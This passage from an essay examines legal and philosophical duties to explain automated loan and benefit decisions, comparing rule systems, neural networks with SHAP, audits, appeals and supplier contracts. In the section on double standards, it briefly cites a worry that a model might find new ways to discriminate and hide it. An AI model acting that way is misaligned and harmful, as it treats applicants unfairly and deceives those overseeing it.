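### Three systems and the same applicant

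Suppose three banks refuse the same woman. The first uses the three rules, the second uses a neural network and calculates SHAP shares, and the third uses a chain that takes 200 rule applications to reach her result.

| Duty | Three rules | Neural network with SHAP | 200-step rule chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain how the system used her data | Yes, with the rules and her facts | Probably, with what-if results instead of SHAP shares | Yes, with a short summary, not the full trace |
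| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, if the rules count as AI | Probably, with the facts that mattered most | Yes, with a short summary |
| Regulation B: give the specific principal reasons | Yes | Yes, if SHAP picks out facts that the network really uses | Easy if one condition failed, hard if hundreds of facts led to the refusal |
| Bank model guidance (not enforceable) | Probably outside it | Covered | Probably outside it |

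The bank with three rules can send the applicant the two sentences that combine those rules and state her late payments and savings. This explanation is short and describes what the system did. It also fits Regulation B, which requires a lender that automatically refuses someone because of a particular factor to name that factor. Before telling her what would have changed the result, the bank should run the altered facts through all its rules.

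SHAP suits Regulation B better than it suits the GDPR. On a points card with independent inputs, SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, which is a method the regulation's commentary accepts. The commentary also allows other methods if their results are substantially similar, but similarity is hard to judge for a neural network because it doesn't give separate points for each factor.

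The way a bank calculates SHAP could also make its letter wrong. One way of averaging can attribute part of the decision to a job change that the network ignores, and a bank that relied on it would list the job change as a reason. Filling in unknown facts from the whole population avoids this.

The Court suggested telling an applicant in the EU how different facts would have changed the decision. SHAP shares don't show this, since two people with identical shares may need different changes to be approved. The bank could instead run its network on altered facts and report the results, as in the letter to the loan applicant, which would meet the duty without SHAP.

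The bank with the long rule chain can't just print the trace, because the Court rejected detailed descriptions of every step. But the trace is still an accurate record that the bank can summarise, and an authority could use it to check the summary.

The difficulty of writing the summary depends on what the chain establishes. If each rule has three conditions, 200 rule applications can rest on as many as 401 facts. If all of them must be true for the applicant to get the loan and one is not, the bank can give a short reason by naming that one, however long the chain is. If there are several ways to qualify, the bank has to say where she failed on each.

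But suppose the bank needs all 401 facts to reach the refusal. Changing any one of them would then break the chain, so none is more of a "principal" reason than the others. A program could test all 401 single changes and all 80,200 pairs in moments, and check whether the bank would still refuse her under another rule. The bank would then have to choose which few facts to put in the letter. It could start with those she can change or those most likely to be wrong, but Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and it isn't clear that either choice would satisfy it.

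None of the three banks would have to explain why its rules or weights are sound. Regulation B doesn't require this, and the guidelines that the Court of Justice cited let a company give either the rationale for a decision or the criteria it used. The bank with three rules could therefore tell the applicant that it wants two months' savings without saying why two months is the right amount.

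## Can an institution answer for a decision when nobody can explain the model?

A bank can meet most of its legal duties without anyone there understanding its neural network. Philosophers disagree about whether the bank is then really accountable for its decisions. Some think it can justify a decision with solid evidence about the model's results. Others think somebody must also know why the model gave the answer it did about a particular person.

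### Results without a mechanism

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies moods. Patients could reasonably take both because there was good evidence that they helped. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued for judging medical AI by the same standard. As Buijsman (2026) sets out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, the argument is that where doctors know little about the causes of a disease, choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for unnecessary tests.

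Explanations can also make a bad treatment look sensible. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because a plausible theory predicted this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong.

The pneumonia models that treated asthma as protective were accurate but dangerous, which may seem to refute this view. A defender can fairly answer that the models were accurate only about who dies after the usual treatment, and that nobody had tested them on who could safely go home. But this answer makes the standard much harder to meet, because many tests of models only compare outputs with old records, whereas a drug trial follows what happens to people who take the drug.

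Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they can reach without it. According to Buijsman, she held that a system's reliability justifies relying on its outputs, and that people can check for discrimination by comparing results between groups. On this account, people who want to combine their own judgement with a model's need to know only which features it considered. This last suggestion looks weak, because showing people which features mattered most improved their decisions little or not at all in experiments.

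Buijsman thinks these arguments rest on the idea that a procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough, which the philosopher John Rawls illustrated with criminal trials. But courts get results right partly by letting the accused see the evidence and answer it. An institution that removes this step can't assume its results will stay as good.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

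*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes but later sincerely give her income as the reason for the loan. Zerilli and colleagues still think people should have some right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demands for a model's inner workings, since nobody expects a judge to describe what happened in her brain. People usually explain even important decisions in a few sentences about one or two decisive factors.

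In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that this makes it acceptable for machines to be equally opaque. His concern is what the hidden process might do. Human thinking is similar from person to person and changes slowly, so people know roughly what mistakes to expect. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly, which makes their mistakes harder to predict. Hill's worry that a model may find new ways to discriminate, and to hide it, is more relevant to benefit claims than his example of an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. Bench-Capon's networks also support Hill's argument, since some of them would have paid a pensioner's benefit to a child, which no official would do.

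A person's stated reason can be useful even if it isn't what led them to the decision. If a caseworker refuses home care because the claimant can dress herself, the claimant can show that she can't, which leaves the refusal without support. A bare score gives her less to contest than the caseworker's one sentence, even though the double-standard argument is right that an institution doesn't owe anyone an account of its network's weights.

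### Acting on a recommendation without its reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a hiring manager, Herbert, whose company uses an accredited system to rank applicants. The system recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, because of a hidden bias, and Herbert follows the recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. People are directly responsible only for what they could have known they were doing, so Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert isn't responsible for the discrimination.

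The developers may not be responsible either. They may have tested the system carefully and could not have foreseen this result, or they may have built the least biased system possible. April would then be in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, although people built the system and used it on her. Baum and colleagues think she should be able to demand an apology from someone who did wrong.

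Herbert's decision is harder if he disagrees with the system. Suppose he had put April in his top three because of her grades, experience and languages. The system may be biased, or it may have ranked her lower because people with those qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so it would be arbitrary either to follow the system or to overrule it. But if he follows it only when he already agrees with it, the company gains nothing from having it.

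The best reply is that Herbert could compare his track record with the system's. Suppose each applicant is either suitable or not, the system is right 90% of the time and Herbert 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26% of cases (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the system is right in 69% of those (0.18 / 0.26), so following it is not arbitrary. But if Herbert follows it every time, his decisions will be identical to the system's and the company won't need him. Baum and colleagues accept that track records sometimes help, but answer that the two records may be equally good and that a record is hard to establish in hiring.

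As a remedy, Baum and colleagues want the system to give the reasons that actually led to its recommendation. But Savulescu, Babic and Cohen argue that explanation layers are supposed to provide such reasons and provide, at most, reasons that would justify the result. If Herbert read an acceptable-sounding reason for rejecting April that wasn't the system's actual reason, he might be less likely to suspect discrimination than if he had read no reason at all.

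Track records also can't settle April's own case. If tests show that 5% of a system's rejections are wrong, then 50 of every 1,000 rejected people have a good complaint, but nobody can tell from the test results which 50. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right to one. How rare they are depends on the institution's other ways of catching mistakes.

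### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman argues that an institution has to be able to explain its decision, which it can sometimes do without explaining the model. An accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment he describes, recruiters using a system that was right 85% of the time did worse than recruiters using one that was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. And a claimant who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was.

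He therefore recommends keeping an opaque model's output well away from the final decision. One hospital AI system suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. At a health insurer, a program pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who decide without its help, so every refusal comes from a person who can explain it.

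Buijsman admits that if an opaque system produces better results even with the problems of oversight and correction, the argument from results no longer counts against it. But he thinks the claimant's interests in being heard and in being able to plan her life still matter.

### What can stand in for an explanation

In *Transparency As Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) propose publishing a system's goal, how its owner measures success, and the evidence that it succeeds. A benefits office might say that it aims to give care to everyone who can't wash or dress alone, and report how many such people it refuses. Voters and claimants could then dispute the goal as well as the results. But as Buijsman points out, a system can be acceptable overall and still be wrong about one person.

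Testing by group can reveal unequal treatment. Suppose officials reassess a random sample of old claims without seeing the original results. Among the people they find eligible, the system had refused 48 of 400 whose first language isn't English (12%) and 30 of 600 others (5%). Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The test is much weaker for small groups. If the system refuses 12% of eligible people in a group, a sample with only eight eligible people from that group will show no wrong refusals 36% of the time. Baum and colleagues add that developers often have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation.

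Equal error rates may not mean equal harm, since one group may lack the savings to live on during an appeal. Narayanan (2026), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, argues more broadly that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a vague connection to what happens to people.

An institution can reconstruct a decision if it has stored the inputs, the exact version of the model, the threshold, and any later steps that changed the result. If the bank had kept only the score of 0.23 and the word "decline", and later moved its limit from 0.15 to 0.25, nobody could tell from the record why it had refused the applicant. With a complete record, an institution can rerun the case, check that it gets the same answer, and see what a corrected fact would have changed, but it can't tell from the record alone whether the model was any good.

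An institution can also prove that it followed its stated procedure without publishing the procedure. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, describes how. Before making any decisions, the agency combines its program with a secret random number, uses a function to turn both into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the program from the string, and the agency can't feasibly find a different program that produces the same string. A court could later ask for the program and the number, recompute the string, and run the case again. The agency can also use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince outsiders that this same program produced a given result from the claimant's data, without revealing the program.

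This rules out favouritism and secret changes to the program, but it doesn't show that the program is correct. If Arkansas had committed to its faulty software, the proofs would still have confirmed that the state applied the same software to everyone.

To find errors, someone outside has to compare the results with what the policy requires. The Arkansas errors came to light because the designer of the rules worked through one woman's assessment himself. An auditor with access to the system can do this for many cases, or submit invented claims that differ only in a diagnosis. If 3,000 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors of a given kind, the auditor can be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 decisions. In an office with 100,000 claims a year, they could still affect nearly 100 people, and the audit can't identify them.

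An appeal in which a person decides afresh does deal with the individual case. The reviewer looks at the evidence without seeing the model's answer and gives her own reasons, which the claimant can dispute. But an appeal helps only the people who bring one. If 1,000 people are wrongly refused, 100 appeal and reviewers correct 80 decisions, 920 people are still wrongly refused. Reviewers must also be willing to disagree with the institution, which is harder to rely on when the institution decides its own appeals, as in Nebraska.

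Fresh review works best where a person can apply the standard directly. An official can check whether someone is able to dress herself, but a loan officer has to predict whether an applicant will default next year, and may do so less accurately than the model. The bank could still correct wrong facts and allow for a month the applicant spent in hospital, but it would have to defend the prediction mainly by pointing to the model's track record.

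### When a supplier has the evidence

An office that buys a system may have few of these things. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, warn that the organisation with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence it needs. The model, the software around it and the servers may belong to three different companies. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds. Suppliers also update their models, so a system an office tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

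Article 86 of the AI Act, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, puts the duty to explain a decision on the "deployer", which here is the office, even if the supplier holds the evidence. Even testing the model by group may require both parties, because the office knows who its claimants are and the supplier has the model.

The office has most influence before it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to keep every version of the model for as long as claimants can appeal or sue, to announce changes in advance, and to admit an auditor the supplier didn't choose. It can also deposit a working copy with a third party in case the supplier closes. A simple test is to pick ten decisions from last year and ask the supplier to reproduce them. If the supplier can't, the office would be unable to defend similar decisions in court.

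### Choosing a system for one benefit

Suppose an office gives home care to people who can't wash, dress or eat without help. Of the 10,000 people who apply each year, 6,000 qualify. A points card based on a nurse's answers to ten questions gets 88% of applications right. A neural network that also uses medical notes gets 91% right. Each has the same error rate for people who qualify and people who don't, so the office would wrongly refuse 720 people if it used the card and 540 if it used the network.

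The office could use the card, the network with an explanation layer, or the network with testing and appeals. The network is more accurate, but the choice also depends on how many wrong refusals the office later corrects. If one in ten of the network's wrong refusals is corrected when the letters give no useful reasons, 486 remain. The card would leave fewer if its clearer letters got at least a third of its own wrong refusals corrected. The office could measure both correction rates in a trial. The card is also the natural choice if the accuracy gap is smaller than in this example, or if nobody in the office can supervise a supplier.

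An explanation layer is most useful when mistakes come mainly from wrong facts, such as notes that belong to another patient. If the refusal letter names the facts behind the decision, the claimant can spot the error and the office can run the network again with the right notes. The layer is a poor safeguard when the network gives too much or too little weight to correct facts, because neither the claimant nor the office may be able to tell whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision.

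The office could also let the model only approve claims, as the insurer did, and have officials decide all the others afresh. Suppose they get 85% of those right:

| | Points card | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people refused, model alone | 720 | 540 |
| Ineligible people accepted, model alone | 480 | 360 |
| Claims that officials decide | 4,240 | 4,180 |
| Eligible people refused, after officials decide | 108 | 81 |
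| Ineligible people accepted, after officials decide | 1,008 | 906 |

With the network, this prevents 459 wrong refusals but adds 546 wrong approvals, because the officials are less accurate than the network. Leaving aside the officials' time, this is worthwhile if wrongly refusing care is at least 1.2 times as bad as wrongly approving it. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher. At an hour per claim, the office would need about 4,200 hours a year, or two to three full-time officials.

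The estimate of 81 is probably too low, since claims that confuse the network may confuse people too. If officials got 40% of those claims wrong, 216 eligible people would still go without care. Officials would also soon notice that 87% of the claims they receive deserve a refusal, and might start refusing claims out of habit. To detect this, the office could mix in some unmarked claims that the network had approved and check whether officials approve them too.

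When officials decide every claim the model doesn't approve, the choice of model matters much less. The card then wrongly refuses 27 more people a year than the network and wrongly accepts 102 more. An office might accept those extra errors in return for a model it can read and can run without a supplier. If the card were right only 75% of the time, or if the office couldn't afford the officials, the case for the network would be much stronger. An office using the network would need regular testing by group, complete records and an easy route to appeal, because its letters would contain little that claimants could dispute.
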